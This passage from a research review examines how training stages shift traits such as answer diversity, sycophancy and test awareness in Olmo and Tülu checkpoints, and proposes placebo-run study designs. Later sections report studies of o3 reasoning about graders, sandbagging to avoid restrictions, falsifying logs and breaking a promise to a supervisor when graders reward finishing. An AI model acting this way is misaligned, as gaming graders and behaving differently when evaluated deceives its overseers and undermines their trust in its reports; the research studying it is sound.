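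They report that the genuine share of the loss is 83% for instruction constraints, 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP (a second programming test) and under 10% for HumanEval. These shares are approximate, and the averages in their appendix imply more than 60% for MBPP rather than 38%. The comparison needs at least two correct responses to a prompt, and in this analysis the base model got only 18% of its HumanEval attempts right. Its score for correct programs therefore comes from few problems, probably the easier ones.

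The loss of diversity matters in practice because taking the most common of several answers helps only if the answers differ. On MATH algebra problems, the Think model without reasoning and the RL-Zero mathematics model were both right about 49% of the time. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 7 points for the Think model and 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as diverse.

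Reward exploitation poorly explains this sameness. An answer checker rewards all correct answers equally, so RLHF with a KL penalty would ideally leave their relative frequencies unchanged. Yet during Instruct's reinforcement learning, diversity among correct GSM8K answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074, while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%. Without a KL penalty, a model that solves a problem in five ways earns the same reward as one that solves it in one way, so training can drift towards whichever solution the model already samples most. The model may also have settled on one layout for its solutions, which would make the vectors more similar even if the methods still differed.

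### How narrowing can imitate growth in another trait

Narrowing can also raise the measured rate of a trait without changing the model's most likely answer to any question. Suppose a model sides with the user 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, for an average of 62%. If training cubes the model's odds on every question, the 70% becomes 93%, the 30% becomes 7%, and the average rises to 76%.

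This may have contributed to the rise in agreement with users' opinions during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues could check whether the three answers they collected per question matched each other more often in the final model. Comparing each checkpoint's most likely answer would remove the effect.

### OLMo 2 and predictions made in advance

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, used a different method to measure diversity in OLMo 2 7B. They show a base model, Qwen2.5 3B, several responses to the same prompt one after another and record how hard each one is for it to predict, in bits per byte. If the responses resemble one another, the later ones become easy to predict. In a trial with ten paraphrases of one text, this figure fell from 0.80 for the first response to 0.16 for the last. With texts of several kinds, it fell only from 0.78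 to 0.31.

Random characters would also stay surprising, so they multiply the last value by a measure of plausibility:

D = C × aₙ,

where aₙ is the surprise of the last response given all the others, averaged over many orderings, and C is 2 to the power of minus the average surprise per byte when the model reads each response alone. On a benchmark of response sets that people wrote to be either similar or varied, the score separated the two kinds somewhat less well than sentence vectors did.

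Before the test, Khoriaty and colleagues registered predictions that diversity would fall from base to SFT, from SFT to DPO, and from base to the final model. They made no prediction about the step from DPO to the final model. For each prompt, they sampled ten responses at each stage and cut them all to the same length.

| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (150) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
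| NoveltyBench (39) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

All three predictions held on both sets of prompts. SFT accounts for 76% of the total fall on AlpacaEval and 63% on NoveltyBench, while reinforcement learning accounts for about 3% and 6%. Khoriaty and colleagues do not rely on the fall in this last step because it is so small.

Some of the fall at SFT may come from the test format. The base model received the bare prompt, while the later models received it in a chat template. No response was longer than 100 tokens, so the score mostly measures how responses begin, and chat models tend to begin in similar ways.

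In this study, variety of wording broadly followed the main score, whereas Karouzos and colleagues found that in Olmo 3 it often rose while variety of meaning fell. The sampling settings might explain the conflict. Their study used a lower temperature and let responses run to 32,768 tokens. Base models often repeat themselves under such conditions, which would lower the starting score for variety of wording.

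In both families, diversity of meaning falls most during SFT, when the model first learns to imitate example responses and has no reward to exploit yet. In OLMo 2, almost all of the change in diversity comes from SFT and DPO, although a graph that also includes RLVR looks like a dose-response curve.

### Remarks about being tested

A model that realizes it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so researchers track how often models mention being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave Olmo 3 checkpoints 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and sampled three responses to each prompt. GPT-5.4 scored every response as showing no awareness of a test, weak or ambiguous signs of awareness, explicit awareness, or a change of strategy because of the test.

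| Stage | 7B: any sign | 7B: explicit or strategic | 32B: any sign | 32B: explicit or strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Final | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

At every stage, at least 93.9% of responses show no sign of awareness. After SFT, only two to seven of the 3,000 responses at each checkpoint clearly express it, so a trend would be hard to detect, and even a true doubling could look like random variation.

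Ambiguous signs are common enough to compare. They increase at SFT in both models. In the 7B model they don't rise consistently afterwards, but in the 32B model the number of responses with any sign rises from 115 to 183 during reinforcement learning. This increase is more than twice its standard error, even if the three responses to a prompt count as one observation. The reward may have favoured such remarks, but a longer reasoning trace also gives a model more chances to write something ambiguous. Counting remarks per thousand tokens would help separate these explanations.

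Heidari and colleagues also looked for awareness in the models' activations. They averaged the difference in activations between prompts that begin "You are talking to a real user" and prompts that mention an AI evaluator, then used this direction to tell test questions from ordinary chat. The direction already partly separated the two in the base models. It changed at SFT, then stayed almost identical through DPO and reinforcement learning. However, it correlated only weakly with which prompts would draw a remark (below 0.19 at every layer).

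Pushing the activations towards the evaluator side during generation made the models remark more on being tested, and this effect did grow at each stage. Later checkpoints may therefore be easier to steer into such remarks, even where they seldom make them on their own.

### Written reasoning that helps other checkpoints

A change during reinforcement learning can also be the improvement the designers wanted. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct on addition problems with two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Each checkpoint answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

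Writing out the reasoning raised the final model's accuracy by 6.2 points but didn't significantly improve either earlier checkpoint. This alone is weak evidence that the effect changed between checkpoints, because the final model's gain isn't statistically significantly different from the SFT model's.

Dalton ran a more informative test by giving each checkpoint reasoning written by another and asking it for the final answer. All three models did about equally well with the same text, and all three did better with the final model's text than with text from the SFT or DPO model. The improvement is therefore in what the final model writes. A habit that merely pleased a judge would be unlikely to help another model add correctly. The three checkpoints share most of their training, so giving the text to a model from another family would be a stronger test, especially since Sullivan and Koller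 found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning traces harder for other models to follow.

Dalton also blocked the models' attention to individual steps in their reasoning and measured how much the later text changed. Blocking steps that carry a digit to the next column changed the text more in the DPO and final models than in the SFT model. DPO made the model more sensitive to these steps without a matching gain in accuracy, so a study that tracked only sensitivity would place the accuracy improvement at DPO, one stage too early.

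These results cover only responses that finished. The final model often failed to stop on six-digit problems, and the number of problems with two finished responses fell from 383 at SFT to 312 at DPO and 291 in the final model. The model seems to have finished its reasoning less often as training went on, though the reasoning it did finish became more useful.

### Comparing the traits

| Trait | Model | Moves most at | During reinforcement learning | Best explanation so far |
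|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | DPO | Steady | Choice of teachers in the preference pairs |
| Agreeing with opinions | Olmo 3 7B | Reinforcement learning | Rises | Unsettled: judge's taste, instruction following or narrowing |
| Instrumental behaviour | Olmo 3 7B Think | Reinforcement learning | Steady, then falls | Unsettled: may reflect cut-off responses |
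| Diversity of meaning | Olmo 3 7B Think | SFT | Recovers slightly | Imitation of a few teachers |
| Diversity of meaning | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | DPO, after a partial recovery | Falls slightly | Preference tuning, then drift on mathematics |
| Diversity | OLMo 2 7B | SFT | Almost steady | Imitation, partly test format |
| Remarks about being tested | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | SFT | No clear trend at 7B, rises at 32B | Habits learned in SFT, perhaps longer reasoning |
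| Usefulness of written reasoning | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Reinforcement learning | Rises | Improved skill |

The traits don't change together, which is evidence against optimization pressure alone driving them all. Agreement with opinions rises during reinforcement learning, as do ambiguous remarks about tests in the 32B model. Designers would probably want neither trait, but both increases have explanations that don't involve the reward favouring the trait. Seven of the eight rows describe Olmo 3, and the sizes of the changes can't be compared between rows because each team used its own prompts and sampling settings.

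## What study design could isolate reward exploitation?

Released checkpoints are consistent with more than one explanation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need new training runs that start from the same public checkpoint and differ in only one respect.

One manageable case to study is the drop in Tülu 3 8B's refusal rate on jailbreak prompts, from 69.7% to 62.0%, during reinforcement learning. The constraint checker may have rewarded compliance, learning mathematics may have weakened the model's safety training, or the rate may simply have drifted. With 300 prompts, the drop is only about twice its standard error if we treat the two sets of answers as independent.

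### Predictions and training arms

Researchers should write down the traits, the expected direction of each change and the main statistical test before training. Otherwise, they could pick a benchmark that rose from among dozens after seeing the results. For Tülu 3's refusals, the three explanations predict different results in five sets of runs, or arms, all starting from the DPO checkpoint.

| Arm | If the model exploits the constraint reward | If learning mathematics erodes safety | If the rate drifts |
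|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward, original KL penalty (0.05) | Refusals fall | Refusals fall | Up in some runs, down in others |
| Original reward, weaker penalty (0.01) | Larger fall | Larger fall | Wider scatter |
| Original reward, stronger penalty (0.1) | Smaller fall | Smaller fall | Narrower scatter |
| Mathematics prompts only | No fall | Refusals fall | Scatter |
| Random rewards | No fall | No fall | Scatter |

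The mathematics-only arm changes the suspected cause directly, as Blank and colleagues did when they reversed the preference labels. The equivalent in Olmo 3 would be to rewrite the judge's instructions so that agreeing with the user earns no extra reward.

The first arm repeats what the developer already did, but the released model can't replace it, because a rerun with the same settings would not reproduce that model exactly. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) show the value of a close control in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, which studies whether a model's probabilities reveal which documents it trained on. They repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B from a public checkpoint, swapped in documents chosen by coin flip, and compared the result with Ai2's own run on otherwise identical data. They then put both models through SFT, DPO and RLVR themselves.

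An 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power) required 13 pairs of documents with Ai2's matching run as the control, but 87 with the checkpoint from before mid-training. Studies that compare a trait before and after a training stage use the second, weaker control.

### What to measure at each checkpoint

KL should be measured on the same prompts as the trait. But a change in refusals itself raises KL on those prompts, so the dose in the main test should be the penalty and step number, which the researchers set. KL is then useful for checking how much training changed the models in the other arms. If the random-reward runs have low KL on jailbreak prompts, their steady refusal rate is weak evidence.

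Holding accuracy fixed is hard because training also changes which questions a model attempts. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions in a factual test unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, trained with reinforcement learning, left 81. A sycophancy test that starts from each checkpoint's own correct answers would therefore use different questions for each one. Blank and colleagues avoid this by using only questions that every model answers correctly, but this leaves out the harder ones, on which models may yield most. It makes sense to report results for both the shared questions and each checkpoint's own set.

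The right way to control for answer length depends on the trait. Refusals are usually short, so comparing only answers of equal length would remove much of the trait being measured. For flattery, researchers can report both the raw rate and the rate among answers of similar length. A cleaner approach is to add a training arm whose reward penalizes departures from the starting model's average length, which holds length steady during training.

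Each trait also needs a negative control, an outcome that the reward should not affect but that other influences, such as narrowing or longer answers, would. For Olmo 3's growing agreement with users' opinions, the control prompt could attribute the same opinion to a stranger the user mentions. If agreement with the stranger grows just as fast, the model is probably following whatever opinion the prompt contains. The control should start at about the same rate as the trait, because rates near 50% change most easily.

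Results on negative controls can change substantially. Banaei and colleagues found that their retrained model assigned arXiv papers that neither model had seen a log-probability 0.042 nats per token higher, probably because it had trained on other arXiv papers. Training on a particular paper added only another 0.023. Without the unseen papers as a control, they would have overstated their main effect by about a factor of two.

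In one of their comparisons, the inserted papers were in LaTeX and the held-out ones came from PDFs. The control failed because the control model could already distinguish the two groups, with a score of 0.84 where 0.5 is chance. Trait prompts and control prompts should likewise match in format, length and subject, or results on the two sets may differ for reasons unrelated to the trait.

Finally, researchers should score the outputs with both the original reward and a better measure. For Tülu 3, they could check whether the model's refusals of training prompts receive lower rewards than its other responses. If they don't, the reward does not directly discourage refusal. When the better measure is a language-model judge, Tu and colleagues recommend changing details such as the prompt format and reporting how much the scores change, because these details can affect scores as much as the gains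 under study. Researchers should also use the same number of samples for every checkpoint and a token limit high enough to avoid cutting off answers.

### The placebo run

A placebo run trains the model as usual but assigns rewards to responses at random, so the reward cannot favour the trait. If the trait grows as much as it does with the true reward, reward exploitation is not needed to explain the growth.

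Random rewards still change the model. Suppose GRPO samples four responses to a prompt and a fair coin decides each reward. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, so training makes the first and third responses more likely and the others less likely. The reverse outcome is equally probable, so the average push is zero, but each individual push is not. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that in an idealized case the raw update g has

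E[g] = 0 and Cov(g) = (1 − 2^(1−G)) F / G,

where G is the number of responses per prompt. F is largest in the directions where a small change in the weights most alters the probabilities of responses the model already gives. The model therefore takes random steps, mostly in directions that affect its existing habits. Each step also changes what it samples next, so accidental changes can build up.

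To see how much a model can improve without feedback on correctness, Mao and colleagues trained 37 checkpoints from the pretraining and mid-training of OLMo 2 7B on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Each run lasted 500 steps. Five of the starting points show the range of results:

| Starting checkpoint | Accuracy at start | True rewards (4 runs) | Random rewards (8 runs) | Random rewards, mean |
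|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.5% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 1% |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 61.5–90.5% | 2–13% | 7% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 98.5–100% | 2.5–77.5% | 40% |
| 13 billion tokens into mid-training | 19% | 98.5–100% | 0–20% | 7% |
| End of mid-training | 20.5% | 99–100% | 0–23.5% | 14% |

At 5 billion tokens into mid-training, true rewards raised accuracy by 86 points on average and random rewards raised it by 27. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would attribute all 86 points to the information in the reward. But the eight random-reward runs vary so much that the 95% interval for their average gain extends from about −1 to 54 points. After another 8 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards lowered average accuracy by 12 points.

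Some of the gains reflect a change in how the model presents its answers. Across mid-training, 15 random-reward runs ended above 50% when the scoring program accepted a final number in any of several forms. When it accepted only the requested answer line, all 15 fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. Random rewards can greatly change how many answers a scoring program accepts, which is a reason to include a placebo in any study of style.

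The effect also depends on the prompts. Mao and colleagues did 32 runs from the last mid-training checkpoint, replacing each question with random tokens but keeping the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Four gained more than 10 points. When random tokens replaced the instruction too, none of 32 runs did. A placebo for a released model should therefore keep the original training prompts.

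This study isn't a ready-made control for Tülu 3 or Olmo 3, because it measured arithmetic rather than traits, left out post-trained checkpoints, and trained only small add-on weights. The random-reward and true-reward runs also differed in more than the reward, since only the random-reward runs had an extra term in their training objective.

For Tülu 3, a closer placebo would award the usual 10 points at random, as often as the checker awarded them at the same step of a matching run. It should keep the penalty for unfinished responses, or the model might stop ending its answers. For Olmo 3, researchers could shuffle the real rewards among the responses to each prompt. Shuffling only the chat judge's scores would test the judge's influence while leaving the answer checks intact.

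### How many test items?

The study of instrumental behaviour in Olmo 3 used 76 scenarios. At a rate of 25%, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 76), or 5 points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points either side. To detect a change from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, independent samples need about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

items per checkpoint. A rise from 25% to 30% requires about 1,250. With 76 items, the rate would have to reach about 46%.

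Giving both checkpoints the same items reduces the number of items needed, because only items whose verdict changes then affect the result. If 10% of items gain the trait and 5% lose it, about 470 items are enough to detect the 5-point rise. Pairing helps much less when verdicts are unstable. In the instrumental-behaviour study, 34% of verdicts changed between SFT and DPO, and at that rate detecting a 5-point rise still takes about 1,070 items. Sampling several responses per item would make the verdicts more stable.

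### Why more items cannot replace more runs

A large test can show that two checkpoints differ, but not whether the same training would produce that difference again. Let s be the standard deviation of the trait's rate between runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the data order and the sampling. If one run is tested on n items, the variance of the measured rate around the recipe's long-run average is

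s² + p(1 − p)/n.

Testing more items reduces only the second term. If s is 3 points and the rate is 25%, one run tested on 1,250 items has a standard error of 3.2 points. Testing it on 10,000 items lowers that only to 3.0. Testing five runs, each on a different set of 250 items, still uses 1,250 items in total but lowers the standard error to 1.8.

Nobody has measured s for the traits in this literature, and it can vary enormously. In the random-reward experiment, final accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4 points among runs from the end of pretraining, but 33 points among runs from 5 billion tokens later. Banaei and colleagues found very little seed noise in a different setting, where two official mid-training runs with different data orders gave unseen documents almost the same probabilities. A pilot study is therefore necessary, because the number of runs depends heavily on s:

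| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs per arm to detect a 5-point difference |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 7 |
| 10 points | 64 |
| 33 points | About 680 |

A handful of runs can also miss an uncommon outcome. Among placebo runs that started from the end of mid-training and trained on ordinary arithmetic problems, none of the first eight gained more than 10 points, but 3 of the full 32 did. If that is the true rate, a set of eight runs will contain no such gain about 45% of the time.

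Extra checkpoints from the same run don't solve this problem, because the checkpoint at step 800 includes every change made up to step 600. If a trait changed by an independent random amount at every step, its total changes by steps 600 and 800 would have a correlation of 0.87. An ordinary regression treats those two points as independent, so random drift can easily look like a trend.

### What else changes with the step number

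In Tülu 3's reinforcement learning, the learning rate falls linearly, so a later step tends to move the weights less than an early one. A falling learning rate can hide forgetting, as it did in the mid-training study. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted early raised the model's log-probability for them by up to 0.084 nats per token, while those inserted near the end raised it by only 0.022 because the learning rate had dropped. But the model also had longer to forget the early documents, and by the end of training this had nearly cancelled their larger initial effect. In a plot of the final result against the insertion step, the model therefore appeared to have forgotten nothing.

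Data order creates a similar problem. If a run happens to contain many constraint prompts between steps 400 and 600, a trait may jump there for that reason alone. Researchers can handle both problems by matching runs across arms. Every run should use the same learning-rate schedule, and the first run in each arm should share one data order, the second run another, and so on. Comparing arms at the same step then cancels the effects of schedule and order, while averaging over seeds shows whether the result depends on a particular order.

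### Which trend tests are suitable?

The Cochran–Armitage test, which checks whether a proportion rises or falls steadily with dose, is suitable if each checkpoint answers different items. If all checkpoints answer the same items, a logistic regression with a separate intercept for each item is more appropriate. Both analyses describe the checkpoints of a single run, so they cannot support a claim about the recipe.

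Researchers should calculate one slope per run, such as the change in the log-odds of the trait per 100 steps. They can then subtract the slope of the matching placebo run and apply a sign-flip test to the differences. This test measures how often randomly reversing the signs would give an average at least as large. With five pairs of runs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. With seven pairs, it is 0.016. Mao and colleagues also treat seeds as the unit of replication and use a test of this kind.

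Page's test can compare the three KL penalties by ranking them within each matched set of runs and checking whether the ranks follow the predicted order. A straight-line slope can miss a trait that rises and then falls, so researchers should also name an intermediate step in advance and test the change up to that point. If they test many traits, they should apply a correction such as Holm's, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values. Mao and colleagues chose their analyses after seeing the results and report a correction across 290 tests.

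### What repeated runs would cost

Each Tülu 3 8B run takes 65 hours on 8 GPUs and costs about $1,040. Five arms of seven runs would cost about $36,000 and occupy one eight-GPU machine for 95 days. If the standard deviation between seeds turned out to be 10 points, each arm would need 64 runs, and the five arms would cost about $333,000.

Starting with only the original and random-reward arms would cut the first figure to about $15,000. If refusals fell equally in both, there would be little reason to pay for the rest.

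Olmo 3 is the better place to look for exploitation of a judge, but repeating its training costs more. If each of the five machines in its week-long 7B Think run had eight GPUs, one repeat would cost roughly $13,000 and 35 repeats about $470,000. Mao and colleagues could do more than 900 runs because each trained only small add-on weights on about 2,000 responses. Runs that small could give a first estimate of seed noise, but a trait that takes a thousand full-size updates to develop might never appear in them.

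## How much do open checkpoints say about deployed commercial models?

Most people use models whose training checkpoints are private, so outsiders must rely on open series and whatever the companies disclose. They cannot tell from a rising curve in an open series whether the developer wanted the trait or whether a commercial model would show the same curve.

### A rising curve does not reveal what the developer wanted

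The theorem that Shapira and colleagues use to explain sycophancy holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, including traits that developers reward on purpose. Suppose a developer deliberately gives one extra point to answers that end with a one-line summary, while raters, without being asked to, give one extra point to answers that flatter the user. If the two traits start at the same rate, ideal RLHF raises them along the same curve, with the same KL divergence at every level of pressure.

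To tell the two cases apart, researchers need evidence from outside the curve:

| Evidence | One-line summary | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour specification | Asks for it | Discourages it |
| Reward data | The scoring rule names it | Raters or a judge prefer it, though their instructions don't |
| Better measure of quality | Steady or rising | Falls as flattery spreads, for example because the model corrects fewer false claims |

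A specification can be hard to apply because wanted and unwanted traits overlap. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, explains that the company designed ChatGPT to be supportive and that this aim can have unintended side effects. Two people may disagree about whether the same encouraging reply is supportive or flattering.

Reward data supports different conclusions depending on the type of reward. Shapira and colleagues argue that if an answer checker favours sycophancy, its designers have specified it badly, since a correct checker would tell right answers from wrong ones. But a learned reward that favours sycophancy may accurately reflect what raters liked, so someone still has to decide whether the developer wanted to satisfy that preference. A drop in measured quality is also ambiguous by itself, because narrow training can weaken other skills, as may have happened in the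 Tülu 3 team's GSM8K trials.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

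OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the update's sycophancy to a combination of changes. One was an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed.

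If this is right, the cause was a different mix of rewards, not necessarily more optimization. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering responses half a point lower than other responses, while user ratings score them one point higher. With 10% of the weight on user ratings, flattering responses score 0.35 points lower overall, and at λ = 2 their rate falls from 20% to 11%. With 40% of the weight on ratings, they score 0.1 points higher, and at the same λ their rate rises from 20% to 23%. Optimization increases flattery once ratings have more than a third of the weight. An open series with a fixed reward can't show the effect of changing the mix.

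There is good evidence that OpenAI didn't want the update to make its model sycophantic. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update within days. The evidence about the cause is weaker. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the rollback removed all the changes at once, so the recovery doesn't show which ones caused the sycophancy. To isolate the effect of the ratings reward, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without it and keep everything else the same.

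OpenAI presumably had the checkpoints for a dose-response test, but its release process included no test for sycophancy, and its account gives no measurements of sycophancy across training. Its other checks looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. Thumbs ratings are one measure in such trials, so OpenAI partly judged the model by the same preference that had helped train it.

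### The goblin audit

A year later, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a much more informative investigation of a less serious habit. The company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A personality called "Nerdy", which users could choose, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

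OpenAI then took responses generated during reinforcement learning and compared the rewards for those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for other responses to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the creature responses in 76.2% of the datasets. This is essentially the reward gap that, in Shapira and colleagues' theory, determines whether a trait grows, and OpenAI measured it on the model's own training responses. The same reward favoured both playful language, which OpenAI wanted, and creature mentions, which OpenAI says it had rewarded unknowingly.

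The company also tracked mentions across training, with and without the Nerdy system prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although the reward applied only with the prompt. Habits can spread beyond the prompts on which they earn reward, so a researcher who used the condition without the prompt as a negative control might have wrongly ruled out the reward as the cause.

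The habit of mentioning goblins could also pass to later models. OpenAI says that SFT data can include responses from earlier reinforcement learning, and it found many examples with creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data. That model's checkpoints could therefore show the inherited habit from SFT onwards.

### Evaluation awareness during o3's training

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, compared an early and a late checkpoint from an experimental OpenAI reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Between the two checkpoints, the share of responses in which the model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

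OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) adds that the run was part of the training of o3, a reasoning model. The increase occurred on tests of alignment, although the run did not train on alignment. The rate stayed at zero on tests of capability. Broader reasoning about graders and oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain all of that increase, because in a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same.

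The evidence that reward exploitation caused these increases in reasoning about graders is incomplete. OpenAI considers such reasoning useful for earning reward, which would explain why training strengthens it. But successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments, so the model was not visibly cheating more as it reasoned more about graders. OpenAI could test the explanation more directly with an audit like the one for goblins, checking whether training responses with this kind of reasoning earned more reward than other responses to the same task.

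The trend would be easy to miss in the released model. Apollo found explicit reasoning about being evaluated in only 2.3% of the released o3's responses, close to the rate at the early checkpoint, though the sets of tests may differ. Metagaming changed unevenly between the late checkpoint and deployment:

| Scenario | Late checkpoint | Deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |
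| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Underperforming on a test to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the first scenario, later training may have removed the reasoning or only taught the model not to write it down. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which.

In Heidari and colleagues' tests of Olmo 3, clear signs of test awareness stayed rare at every stage, with little hint of a rise this large. Their honesty prompts differ from Apollo's scenarios, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat a flat curve in an open model as reassurance about a commercial one.

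### Setting the grader against the developer

If a reward favours what the developer wants, a model that follows the developer's wishes and one that tries to please the grader behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo and OpenAI, separate the two by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune one copy of a model on invented documents in which OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

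R(grader prefers f, leadership prefers the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, leadership prefers f),

where R is how often the copy uses style f. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. They repeated this with users, and with a fictional EU law, in place of the leadership.

The model increasingly sided with the grader across four checkpoints of the o3 run, averaged over 14 coding tests. Its behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, which is evidence against a general increase in how readily it follows the documents. The trend was clear on short Python tasks and on a test of promise-keeping, but mixed on two of the other main tests.

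In the promise-keeping test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The copies now disagree about whether the grader rewards honesty or finishing the task, with leadership wanting the opposite:

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
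| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though leadership now supposedly preferred finishing the task.

This is better evidence about motive than a rising trait alone, because here what the grader rewards differs from what the developer wants. It still comes from one training run, and the extra fine-tuning may affect early and late checkpoints differently. For example, a model trained longer on graded coding tasks might apply claims about graders more easily. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations, including better learning of the documents and longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explains the results.

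The method detects only part of what counts as reward exploitation. A model can learn a rewarded habit without any concept of a grader, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its models mentioned goblins to please a grader.

The method should also work on open checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues applied it to versions of two open-weight models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Researchers could run the same test on Olmo 3's step checkpoints, replacing OpenAI with Ai2 in the documents, though a 7B model may represent the concept of a grader less clearly.

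### What carries over from the open recipes

Findings from open checkpoints may apply to deployed commercial models because developers train their models in broadly similar ways. Yang and colleagues write that training pipelines have converged on a "quasi-standard" of pretraining, SFT and preference tuning. They treat open models as convenient examples of a wider class, and conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than human preferences are.

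OpenAI's description of its own training fits that outline, but the details differ in ways that matter for sycophancy.

| | Main open series | OpenAI's account of ChatGPT models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | Fixed pairs, mostly written and ranked by language models | Several reward signals, which can include ratings from users |
| Reinforcement learning rewards | Answer checkers, plus a language-model judge in Olmo 3 | Correctness, helpfulness, safety, user approval and others |
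| Updates after release | Few | Five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year |

The strongest objection to Yang and colleagues' broader conclusion is that none of their three model families trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a product's users, or used reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human choices. Their results are evidence that DPO and its relatives add little sycophancy in some open recipes. They don't conflict with OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy, which concerns a kind of reward they didn't test. InternLM2's chat models from before and after RLHF would be a closer comparison, though they are old.

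Reward type may also determine where a trait appears. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, while a model trained with answer checkers may be most aware of it in coding. If so, a sycophancy test in ordinary chat could miss the effect in the second model.

Differences in scale also make it hard to generalize from open checkpoints to commercial models. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models were more sycophantic, but Huang and Cai's results for Tülu 3 moved in opposite directions at 8B and 70B. A larger model may also start with a different rate of agreeing with false claims. If that rate is only 1% because the model knows the answer well, one extra point of reward at λ = 2 raises it to 7%, compared with 65% for a model that starts at 20%. The size of an effect in a 7B model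 is therefore a poor guide to its size in a much larger one, even if the reward is identical.

Differences in teacher data also complicate the comparison. Blank and colleagues reversed the direction of Tülu 3's change just by replacing the teachers, so a commercial developer could get either result from the same objective, depending on its choice of teachers.

Findings about what can happen are the most likely to apply to commercial models despite these differences. For example, sycophancy can rise without any obvious source in the preference data, as it did in Olmo 3. The rule that a trait grows when it covaries with reward also applies to user ratings and learned rewards, at least in the ideal case. Estimates of each stage's share of a trait and of the size of the change don't carry over, and neither do findings of no change.

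### Measurements inside commercial training

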